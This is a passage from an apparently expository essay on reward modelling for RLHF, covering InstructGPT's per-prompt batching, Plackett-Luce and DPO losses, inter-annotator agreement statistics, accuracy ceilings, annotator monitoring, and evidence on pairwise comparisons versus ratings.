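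OpenAI solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The gradients from those pairs are combined into one parameter update, and the responses don't appear again in that epoch. Anything the network memorises about them therefore can't help it until the next epoch.

Grouping also saves computation. The expensive part of training is running a response through the network, which now processes nine responses instead of 72, just as the contractors had only nine to read. All 36 reward gaps are then simple subtractions. In pseudocode, the procedure looks like this:

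```
for each batch of 64 prompts:
    total = 0
    for each prompt x with responses y_1 ... y_K:
        for each i from 1 to K:
            s_i = reward_model(x, y_i)        # one pass per response
        pairs = every (w, l) with y_w ranked above y_l   # no ties
        total += mean over pairs of -log(sigmoid(s_w - s_l))
    update the parameters once to reduce total / 64
```

Ouyang and colleagues say that validation accuracy and loss were both "much improved" over training on shuffled pairs. Lambert notes that averaging within each prompt also gives prompts equal weight, so each pair from a longer ranking counts for less. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6. Equal weighting is sensible if the pairs from one ranking largely repeat each other, but OpenAI's stated reasons were to reduce overfitting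 and computation.

### Scoring the whole ranking at once

The pairwise loss treats the 36 pairs in a ranking as though they were 36 separate contests. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It describes a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response from all K, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

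P(1, 2, …, K) = ∏ e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + … + e^(r_K))

where the product runs over k from 1 to K. For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

If three responses A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the probability of choosing A first is 0.665 and the probability of then choosing B over C is 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.486. The pairwise loss instead multiplies the probabilities that A beats B (0.731), A beats C (0.881) and B beats C (0.731), giving 0.471. These products add up to only 0.873 across all six possible rankings. The remaining 0.127 is the probability of circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. The pairwise loss is therefore not the true likelihood of a ranking, though it pushes the scores in the same general direction.

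Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare the two losses mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. If annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, both losses arrive at the right weights as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, the ranking loss gets closer to those weights than the pairwise loss does from the same rankings. This supports OpenAI's shortcut as a sound method, but not the most efficient one. For smaller datasets, the paper's guarantees look better for the pairwise loss as rankings get longer, although Zhu and colleagues suspect that this reflects a loose proof rather than a real advantage.

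The ranking loss's efficiency depends on a strong assumption about annotators. Under Plackett-Luce, the results for pairs with no response in common are independent, even within a single ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that a researcher could then get several independent comparisons of A and B from one person by putting several copies of each in one list. The paper considers this improbable, since someone who prefers A to B once will prefer it every time. If an annotator's errors are correlated in this way, a ranking contains less information than the model implies, and the ranking loss has a smaller advantage than predicted.

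Ties are also easier to handle with pairs. OpenAI could drop the tied pairs and keep the rest of the ranking, whereas the basic Plackett-Luce formula needs a complete order. Lambert notes that the Starling models, an early family of openly available chat models, used the ranking loss. But the pairwise loss has remained the standard.

### Whether the scores need to be probabilities at all

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model has to predict how often people will choose each response. Sun and colleagues argue that some uses require less. If the reward model only has to pick out the best response, the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter as long as the scores are in the right order. Sun and colleagues call this correct ordering "order consistency", and the pairwise loss is only one way to train for it.

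They also test a simpler alternative, which splits each pair, labels one response a winner and the other a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers one response at a time. The reward is the classifier's raw output, before its conversion into a probability. Because the method never subtracts one score from another, it works with standard classification software, including software that uses decision trees.

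Sun and colleagues ran over 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models stood in for the annotators, and the experimenters varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%. In the main comparison, each newly trained reward model chose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their results fell less as the labels got worse, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

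The simulated annotators made mistakes with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and the classifiers still tended to perform better. So even if the formula describes annotators perfectly, the loss derived from it may not give the best results on a limited set of noisy labels. Noisy labels are realistic, since OpenAI's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. But the experiments trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of the text, whereas OpenAI trained a full language model, so the ranking of the two methods might not hold for OpenAI's model.

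The test also suited order consistency. Choosing the highest of 500 scores uses only their order, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the distances between them. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty. In InstructGPT's notation, it is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_SFT is the starting model and β the weight of the penalty, which OpenAI set to 0.02. Consider two responses that are equally likely at the start. With a gap of 0.05, the ideal policy would produce the better one about 12 times as often as the other, and with a gap of 0.1 about 148 times as often. PPO may stop well short of this ideal policy, but a reward model with the right order and the wrong distances can still lead to a different policy.

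In the same experiments, the simulated annotators also compared responses to different prompts. These comparisons put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which ordinary pairs can't do, although adding one constant to every score still doesn't change the loss. The reward models trained on them did better, especially where the responses to any one prompt were so similar that the labels were mostly noise. People may not be able to make these judgements reliably, however. An existing reward model can easily score a poem against a tax answer, but a contractor might have no idea how to compare them.

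### Using the loss without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same loss to the policy itself. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy above and solves it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would be very hard to calculate, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But the pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, leaving

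−log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)] )

Training on the DPO loss makes the winning response more probable relative to the losing one, measured against the starting model, with no separate reward model and no PPO. DPO uses the same coarse labels, and having a single label per pair causes the same problem. Sun and colleagues note earlier findings that DPO can overfit badly when one response always wins, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In DPO, the gap is a ratio of the policy's own probabilities, so letting it grow without limit can drive the losing response's probability towards zero, even if the annotator only slightly preferred the winning response.

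## What inter-annotator agreement measures and what it limits

A single label shows which response one annotator preferred, but not whether another annotator would agree. To find out, researchers give the same comparison to several people. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label.

Stiennon and colleagues publish a hard comparison between two summaries of a Reddit post, which seven annotators judged. The poster is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she is struggling to organise her bridal party. The first summary covers both problems but says she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which is not quite what she wrote. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. Of the 21 pairs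 of annotators, six agree on the first summary and three on the second, so raw agreement is 9 out of 21, or 43%. A published agreement rate is an average over many comparisons, most of which split less evenly.

### InstructGPT's two figures

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group who had labelled none of it agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues fairly call these rates "quite high" for such a complex task, and later in the paper they just as fairly cite the first rate, rounded to 73%, as a sign that the contractors "disagree with each other on many examples".

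The second group's higher figure is surprising because they had not taken the screening test. The test favoured people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers, so the screened team might be expected to agree more among themselves. The gap of almost five points is too large to be sampling error, and Ouyang and colleagues don't explain it. One possibility is that the two groups judged different comparisons. OpenAI hired the second group to help evaluate finished models, and a GPT-3 response is often easy to tell from an InstructGPT response, whereas most training comparisons were between responses from similar models.

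Ouyang and colleagues also report the two rates without saying how they counted ties, which their labelling instructions encouraged. The counting method can change the rate substantially. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. On 60 pairs both name a winner, and they agree on 48 of these. On 10 pairs both call a tie, and on the other 30 only one does. Agreement is 80% if every pair with a tie is excluded, but 58% if a tie counts as a third label.

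| How ties count | Calculation | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out any pair with a tie | 48 / 60 | 80% |
| Give half credit when only one person calls a tie | (48 + 10 + 15) / 100 | 73% |
| Treat a tie as a third label | (48 + 10) / 100 | 58% |

The annotators behave the same way in every row. Stiennon and colleagues do state their rule, which was to leave out every comparison on which either person was indifferent and to ignore how confident the two were in their choices. If OpenAI kept that rule for InstructGPT, the 72.6% covers only the pairs on which both people had a preference.

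### How agreement depends on the pairs

Agreement rates vary with the difficulty of the comparisons as well as the care of the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often they agreed with one another about which of two summaries was better. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other.

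The 95% agreement rate shows that thoughtful people can settle most of their differences about a summary, but not that they would have reached the same answer separately. Discussion can raise agreement by bringing out an error that one person missed, but also by leading the less confident person to give way.

The annotators' agreement also seems to have fallen as the models improved. Two annotators agreed 70.8% of the time on pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, but only 60.4% of the time (with a standard error of 5.9 points) on pairs from a model of the same size trained with human feedback. Once a model has learned to avoid obvious faults, annotators have to choose between two decent summaries. A team that collects new comparisons from its latest policy, as OpenAI did for some of InstructGPT's data, could therefore see agreement drop even if its annotators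 are as careful as before.

Ouyang and colleagues compare their 72.6% agreement rate with the 73 ± 4% agreement between researchers in the summarisation project. InstructGPT's error margins are 95% confidence intervals, but the earlier paper's are single standard errors, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 81%. The researchers were also comparing short summaries from one model, while InstructGPT's contractors worked on tasks ranging from stories to tax questions. The similar figures are therefore weak evidence that the contractors were as consistent as researchers would have been.

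### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random between two responses will still agree half the time. With four responses to choose from, they will agree a quarter of the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes this difference:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by labelling at random, and 1 when they always agree. There are several versions, which differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. The simplest assumes that a person labelling at random picks each option equally often, which is reasonable if the responses appear in random order.

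Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, and found that the researchers themselves agreed with each other on only about 60% of these choices. Agreement in the summarisation project, where the choice was between two, was 73%. The two figures are almost the same after correcting for chance agreement, which is higher with two options than with four.

| Who judged | Options | Raw agreement | Chance | Corrected |
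|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers | 4 | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Same project, hardest pairs | 2 | about 65% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Same project, easiest pairs | 2 | about 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: training annotators | 2 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: held-out annotators | 2 | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

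The first two rows show that raw agreement rates can mislead when formats differ, but they don't prove that the two groups were equally consistent. Ziegler and colleagues judged the mood of story continuations as well as summaries, and different models wrote the texts. The correction adjusts only for the number of options. The rates for hard and easy pairs, which come from the same researchers doing the same task, are further apart after correction than before. InstructGPT's corrected figures are right only if OpenAI excluded ties, since a third possible label would change the chance level.

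### Whether 73% agreement caps the reward model's accuracy

A reward model can predict annotators' choices more than 73% of the time even if annotators agree with each other on only 73% of pairs. Agreement would set a ceiling on accuracy if the reward model behaved like one more annotator. But when two annotators disagree, it may be because either of them made an unusual choice, and a reward model can avoid unusual choices by always giving the higher score to the response that most people would prefer.

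None of the papers calculates the resulting cap, but it follows from elementary probability under a few assumptions. Annotators come from one pool and choose independently. There are no ties, and the reward model sees the responses but not the annotator's identity. Its accuracy is the share of single labels that it predicts correctly. Suppose that a proportion p of the pool, at least half, prefers one response in a pair. Two annotators agree if both choose the majority's response or both choose the other one, so

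agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible reward model picks the response that most annotators prefer, which matches a single annotator's label with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, so p ≈ 0.836. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed about 83.6%, eleven points above the agreement rate.

The cap on a reward model's accuracy is lower if some pairs are much clearer than others. In the extreme case, annotators are unanimous on a share u of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Their agreement rate is then u + (1 − u)/2, so 72.6% agreement requires u to be 0.452. The best possible reward model gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the others, so its accuracy is also 72.6%.

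| How annotators split | Raw agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| 95 to 5 on half the pairs, 65.3 to 34.7 on the rest | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| Unanimous on 45.2% of pairs, 50 to 50 on the rest | 72.6% | 72.6% |

These extremes are the limits for any mixture of clear and close pairs. On a single pair, the best accuracy exceeds the agreement rate by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is zero if the pair is unanimous or evenly split and positive otherwise, so the cap can't be lower than the agreement rate. The cap is highest when p is the same for every pair, because for a given average agreement, any variation in p lowers its average. InstructGPT's figure therefore puts the cap between 72.6% and 83.6%, or between about 71% and 85% allowing for sampling error.

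The true cap depends on why annotators disagree. It is near the top of the range if they make occasional mistakes on every kind of pair, and near the bottom if they disagree only on pairs where the two responses are equally good.

Stiennon and colleagues collected several labels for some of their summary comparisons. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If the disagreements had all been about toss-ups, using a majority of three would not have raised agreement, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. If annotators had split in the same proportion on every pair, and the researchers had belonged to the same pool as the annotators, agreement would have risen to about 78%. The observed 77% is close to this, which suggests that the cap for summaries was in the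 upper part of its range. InstructGPT's prompts may have produced more toss-ups, since many of them asked for stories or ideas.

Data from Stiennon and colleagues also test the simple ceiling directly. On summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, two annotators agreed 68.6 ± 1.7% of the time. The larger reward model agreed with an annotator 70.8 ± 1.8% of the time, which is above the supposed limit, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The combined choice of at least three other annotators predicted an annotator's label 74.4 ± 2.0% of the time, almost six points above the agreement rate. So an annotator's choices were more predictable than the agreement rate between two annotators suggested.

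All these caps apply to predicting one person's label. A reward model tested against the majority choice of a large panel can in principle be right on nearly every pair where the panel has a clear preference, even if its training labels came from individuals who often disagreed.

### Predicting the choices of new annotators

Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, which shows how far the contractors shared preferences. They left out each group in turn and used three random seeds (different starting points for training). The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time.

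The difference of 2.8 points is small. Random guessing would get 50%, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new people's labels. Most of the preferences they had learned must have been shared across the team. But the people in the fifth group had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and used the same chat room as the others, so good results on their labels are weak evidence of how well a reward model would predict the public's preferences.

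The reward model's 72.4% accuracy is also almost identical to the 72.6% agreement rate. If the agreement rate were the ceiling on accuracy, the model would have learned everything it could from the labels. By the calculation above, it could be at its limit or as much as eleven points below it. Finding out which would require repeated labels on the same pairs, and OpenAI had just one label for most comparisons.

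A reward model can be nearly as accurate as a person and still make different mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits to improve summaries. The reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. A bias towards length pushes the scores the same way each time, so it doesn't cancel out over many comparisons as human errors, which are partly random, tend to do.

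### Checking individual annotators

Researchers also use agreement rates to manage annotators. In the summarisation project, new annotators did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and on some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After that, 10–20% of each person's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate agreement rates and show people where they had differed from others. The researchers kept the best annotators throughout the project and dismissed the weakest.

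Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence helped less than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. This fits how the loss works, because someone who makes the better choice 60% of the time will push the scores in the right direction more often than not, so their labels still add information, only more slowly.

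A company can also mix test questions with known answers into the work. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for Ziegler and colleagues, first gave a large number of comparisons to a few trusted people and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then added these to the freelancers' work and removed anyone who did badly on them. Questions selected this way are easier than average because comparisons that divide trusted annotators are excluded. They can help identify people who aren't reading the responses, but are less useful for judging how well someone handles close comparisons. Scale's test questions also became easier to spot over time, because they contained text from the original model, while the real work contained text from a policy that changed during training.

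*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference labels often have no correct answer to test against. An annotator who disagrees with an expert may be careless, or may just have different tastes. The finished model's performance doesn't help much in judging an annotator either, because it arrives late and reflects the work of many annotators at once. The paper proposes self-consistency monitoring, which checks an annotator's answers against each other instead of against an expert's.

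Liu and colleagues use a simple model of careless work, in which an annotator considers a pair properly and gives a real preference with some probability, and otherwise picks at random. A rough calculation, which uses their model but is not from their paper, shows why self-consistency could be a better test than agreement with an expert. Suppose a company wants to distinguish an annotator who is careful 90% of the time from one who is careful 50% of the time. If careful people agree with an expert on 72.6% of pairs, the first annotator will match the expert about 70% of the time and the second about 61%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 300 checks. If the company instead shows each annotator the same pairs twice, and careful people always repeat their choice, the first will be consistent about 90% of the time and the second about 62%, so about 20 repeated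 pairs are enough.

The advantage depends heavily on careful annotators making the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If that were typical of careful work, the company would need about 250 repeated pairs, almost as many as the expert checks. Repeating the pairs sooner would raise consistency, but partly because annotators would remember their first answers.

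Liu and colleagues also study how a company should pay annotators based on such checks. They compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises linearly with measured quality. Neither scheme works as well as it would if the company could see the quality of every label, but more checks reduce the shortfall. Four times as many checks reduce it to about a quarter under linear pay, but only to a little under half under the fixed bonus.

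Checking annotators for self-consistency or agreement gives them a reason to do well on the check itself. Someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly self-consistent without reading either one, and if the whole team does the same, its agreement rate will also be perfect.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result of the agreement formula. So if every pair has an objectively better response, 72.6% agreement is equally consistent with annotators picking it 83.6% or 16.4% of the time. Agreement measures how consistently annotators choose the same response, but not whether they choose the one the designers wanted.

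Annotators are unlikely to be wrong that often across all comparisons, but they can be on a particular kind. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, for example, three annotators compared a copied summary with the post writer's own for each of 1,024 Reddit posts, and the majority preferred the copied one 96% of the time. The annotators had some reason to like copying, since it kept most summaries accurate. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't believe the copied summaries were better than the human ones, and concluded that the annotators had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

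Their agreement figures fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other on 61 ± 5% of choices among four summaries, and the annotators agreed with each other on 46 ± 2%. An annotator and a researcher agreed on only 38 ± 5%, less than two members of either group did, so the annotators seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. The evidence is limited because the margins are wide and the paper is inconsistent. Its table gives these figures, but its main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators. If the table is right, hiring more annotators from the same pool would have measured the annotators' standard more reliably, but not the researchers' standard.

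## Whether coarse labels bring annotators closer to the true objective

Two people who would never give a response the same mark out of seven may still agree that it is better than another response. Reducing their judgements to a winner and a loser therefore looks like a way to get more agreement, and perhaps better labels too. The argument runs as follows:

1. People use rating scales differently. Some give high marks freely, while others hardly ever do.
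2. A choice between two responses doesn't depend on how the annotator uses the scale.
3. Annotators will therefore agree more often on comparisons than on ratings.
4. Labels that annotators agree on are closer to the true objective.

This reconstruction combines claims from different papers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) say in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that comparisons avoid "calibration issues", such as a tendency to give inflated or conservative scores. Christiano and Ziegler and their colleagues chose comparisons because people seemed to make them more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) report in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that comparisons are generally assumed to be higher-quality data than ratings. They measure data quality by how often annotators agree, which nearly assumes the fourth claim.

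### What a comparison cancels out

Suppose that annotator a's rating of a response y is

r_a(y) = o_a + s_a · q(y)

where q(y) is the quality that the annotator perceives. The offset o_a is higher for generous markers, and the scale s_a, which is always positive, is larger for people who spread their marks widely. The difference between the annotator's ratings of two responses is then

r_a(y_1) − r_a(y_2) = s_a · [q(y_1) − q(y_2)]

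The offset cancels, and the scale affects the size of the difference but not its sign, so annotators who perceive the same quality will pick the same winner however they use the rating scale.

For example, one annotator rates three responses 7, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 1. None of the ratings match, but the annotators agree on the order of all three pairs. Ratings can be compared this way only when both ratings in a pair come from the same person, because the first annotator gave a 4 to the worst response and the second gave a 4 to the best.

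These ratings don't fit the formula exactly, because the middle response is closer to the worst for one annotator and closer to the best for the other. Rounding could explain this. If the three qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, both annotators have a scale of 3, and their offsets are 3.9 and 1.1, then the unrounded ratings are 6.9, 5.4 and 3.9 for one and 4.1, 2.6 and 1.1 for the other. The annotators might also spread out their ratings in different parts of the scale. They would still rank the responses in the same order, as long as each gives better responses higher ratings.

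Rounding can also erase the order. An annotator with an offset of 5 and a scale of 0.4 would arrive at 5.4, 5.2 and 5.0, and enter a 5 for all three. Comparing those ratings gives three ties, even if the annotator could easily have ranked the responses. This is one reason to ask people for comparisons directly instead of calculating them from ratings. Another is that an annotator's offset can change during a long day's work, as Shah and colleagues note, and it doesn't cancel if it changes between two ratings.

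### Whether people judge better when they compare

If the difference between two ratings equals the true difference in quality plus a normally distributed error of known size, recording only which response was rated higher preserves at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about that true difference. It preserves less when one response is clearly better.

But people may not choose between two responses by mentally rating each one. If direct comparisons have smaller errors, they can make up for the lost information. For that to happen under the same assumptions, the error for a close pair has to be about 20% smaller than the error in the difference between two ratings.

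Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets, treating a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons calculated from scores |
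|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% |

People made fewer errors on every task when they compared items directly than when they scored them. They also finished the comparisons faster, though a comparison takes one answer and scoring both items takes two. The largest improvement was on distances, perhaps because people can know that one journey is longer than another without any idea of the mileage.

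Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error rate for these two tasks is how often people contradicted each other. These tasks are also the most like judging a chatbot's responses, and comparing had an advantage of only 2 points for taglines and 5 for search results.

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, because a comparison contains less information than a score. For three of the tasks with known answers, Shah and colleagues estimated the values from either five people's scores or five people's comparisons. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three. Their squared error was about half that of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), somewhat lower for piano notes, and very slightly higher for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

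Their mathematical analysis similarly shows that comparing is better than scoring when its errors are small enough relative to those of scoring. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that the choice depends on the two error levels and the range of quality among the items, but not on the number of items or judgements. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both kinds of error on a few items with known answers before choosing a format. That advice is hard to follow for stories and cover letters, which have no known answers.

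### Whether annotators agree more on comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared ratings with pairwise choices on translations from German into English. They chose 400 pairs in which the two translations were similar in length but far apart on an automatic measure of quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose between the two translations in each pair or answered that they had no preference. The researchers repeated a quarter of the pairs to see how consistent each person was.

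Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, and it works for groups of annotators and graded scales. Alpha was 0.231 for the ratings and 0.239 for the comparisons, so agreement was about equally low in both formats. The choice of pairs should have raised agreement on the comparisons, because the two translations in a pair differed more in quality than usual.

Participants were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing translations (average alpha 0.51) than when rating them (0.40), but with only 30 people this difference could easily be chance. They also found comparing slightly easier. They struggled most to choose between translations that were similar, or similarly bad. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that these ambiguous pairs explain why people who were consistent with themselves still disagreed with each other.

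Agreement (alpha) rose to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons when the researchers left out participants who often contradicted themselves. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these figures as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But they come from only eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 people who made comparisons, so they depend heavily on who was left out.

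Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate computer science course, judge language model responses in both formats. The responses came from 720 pairs in Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each annotator rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response in a pair or said that neither was better. Two annotators judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

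To put the formats on the same footing, Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each person's two ratings into a preference or a tie.

| | Preferences calculated from ratings | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Weighted kappa also corrects for chance, and it gives partial credit for near misses. Direct choices produced more exact matches but also more contradictions, at 19% of pairs against 14%. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing is easier or less ambiguous than rating. Their annotators were students with an hour's training, and a team with detailed instructions might give a different result. But together with the translation study, the experiment suggests that asking for comparisons increases agreement only slightly, if at all.

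### Agreement that comes from having fewer labels

Raw agreement can rise when researchers merge categories, even if no annotator's judgement has changed. Labels that matched before the merger still match, and some that differed now match too. With only one possible label, agreement would be 100%.

Two people who rate responses from 1 to 5 at random give a response the same rating 20% of the time. If a program converts their ratings of two responses into "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", the results match 36% of the time. If the two people instead pick a winner at random, they agree 50% of the time.

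The ratings in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study show a similar increase. Two annotators gave a response the same rating 35.7% of the time, but matched on 54% of pairs after the conversion. Agreement rose by 18 points, compared with the 16 expected from random ratings. The comparison is only approximate, because the 35.7% is measured on single responses and the 54% on pairs.

Whether agreement beyond chance also rose depends on how chance is corrected for. The simple formula that subtracts chance agreement, with chance levels of 20% and 36%, gives a rise from about 0.20 to 0.28, but weighted kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.38. The simple formula treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, so its result improves when the conversion removes small differences in how people use the scale. Weighted kappa hardly penalises those differences, so removing them raises it less.

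Forcing people to choose between nearly equal responses can raise raw agreement while making the labels noisier. In the direct-choice format, Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators said 20% of the time that neither response was better. Their published figures imply that two annotators picked the same winner on about 50% of pairs, picked opposite winners on 19%, and both declined to choose on 9%. On the other 22%, only one declined.

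If the form had required a winner and the people who declined to pick one had guessed, raw agreement would have risen from 59% to about 66%, but agreement after the simple correction for chance would have fallen from about 0.36 to 0.31. Assuming they guessed is pessimistic, because some might have had a slight but real preference. OpenAI largely avoided this problem with InstructGPT by letting contractors give ties and then dropping them. Datasets that require a winner for every pair are more exposed to it.

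### Removing scale differences without discarding the ratings

If the problem is that people use the scale differently, researchers can correct for that directly. They subtract each annotator's average rating from that annotator's ratings, then divide by the standard deviation of those ratings, which measures their spread. Under the offset-and-scale formula, this removes both o_a and s_a, as long as the annotators rated similar sets of responses.

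In the earlier example, this correction, called standardising, turns 7, 5 and 4 into 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, and 4, 3 and 1 into 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. The ratings are now close, although the annotators still differ on whether the middle response is above or below average. Standardising also keeps information that comparisons lose about the distances between ratings.

When Kreutzer and colleagues standardised their participants' ratings, alpha rose from 0.231 to 0.282, a statistically significant improvement. The standardised ratings also had a higher alpha than the comparisons, at 0.239, but that difference was not significant. Kreutzer and colleagues had no similar way to correct the comparisons for individual habits.

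They also trained a reward model on each kind of label and tested both on new translations. A good reward model should give higher scores to translations that need less editing to match a reference translation, so its scores should correlate negatively with the amount of editing. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Using these reward models to train a translation system raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model.

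Human error doesn't seem to be the main reason comparisons did worse here. When the researchers replaced the human comparisons with simulated ones, calculated from reference translations, the correlation was still −0.13. They suspect the reward models overfitted the small training set. With only 800 translations, the extra information in a rating may have mattered more than it would in a dataset of InstructGPT's size.

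OpenAI probably had enough data to standardise its contractors' ratings. If about 40 contractors had shared the reward model's training prompts equally, with four to nine responses to each prompt, each person would have rated between 3,300 and 7,500 responses. But they may not have rated similar sets, because they could skip prompts outside their expertise. Someone who was given mostly poor responses would have a low average for good reason, and subtracting it would make those responses look better than they were. A comparison avoids this problem because one person judges two responses to the same prompt. It also works for people who use different parts of the scale unevenly, which standardising doesn't fully correct.

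These advantages don't require a label that records only the winner. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) argues that when annotators have already indicated how strongly they prefer a response, reducing their answer to a binary label wastes their effort and may lose useful information.

### Whether ratings and choices measure the same thing

The algebra depends on annotators perceiving the same quality whether they rate responses or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this by collecting both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen people rated single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged each item. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from the direct choices in 59.4% of cases.

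Most of these mismatches involved ties. In 45.0% of all cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, they produced opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time.

Some mismatches would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same, because different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among annotators making direct choices, giving half credit when only one side was a tie, and found that one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. With the same half credit, the two formats agree about 63% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority of three is more stable than one person's choice, but they suggest that ordinary disagreement and the treatment of ties could account for much of the 59.4%.

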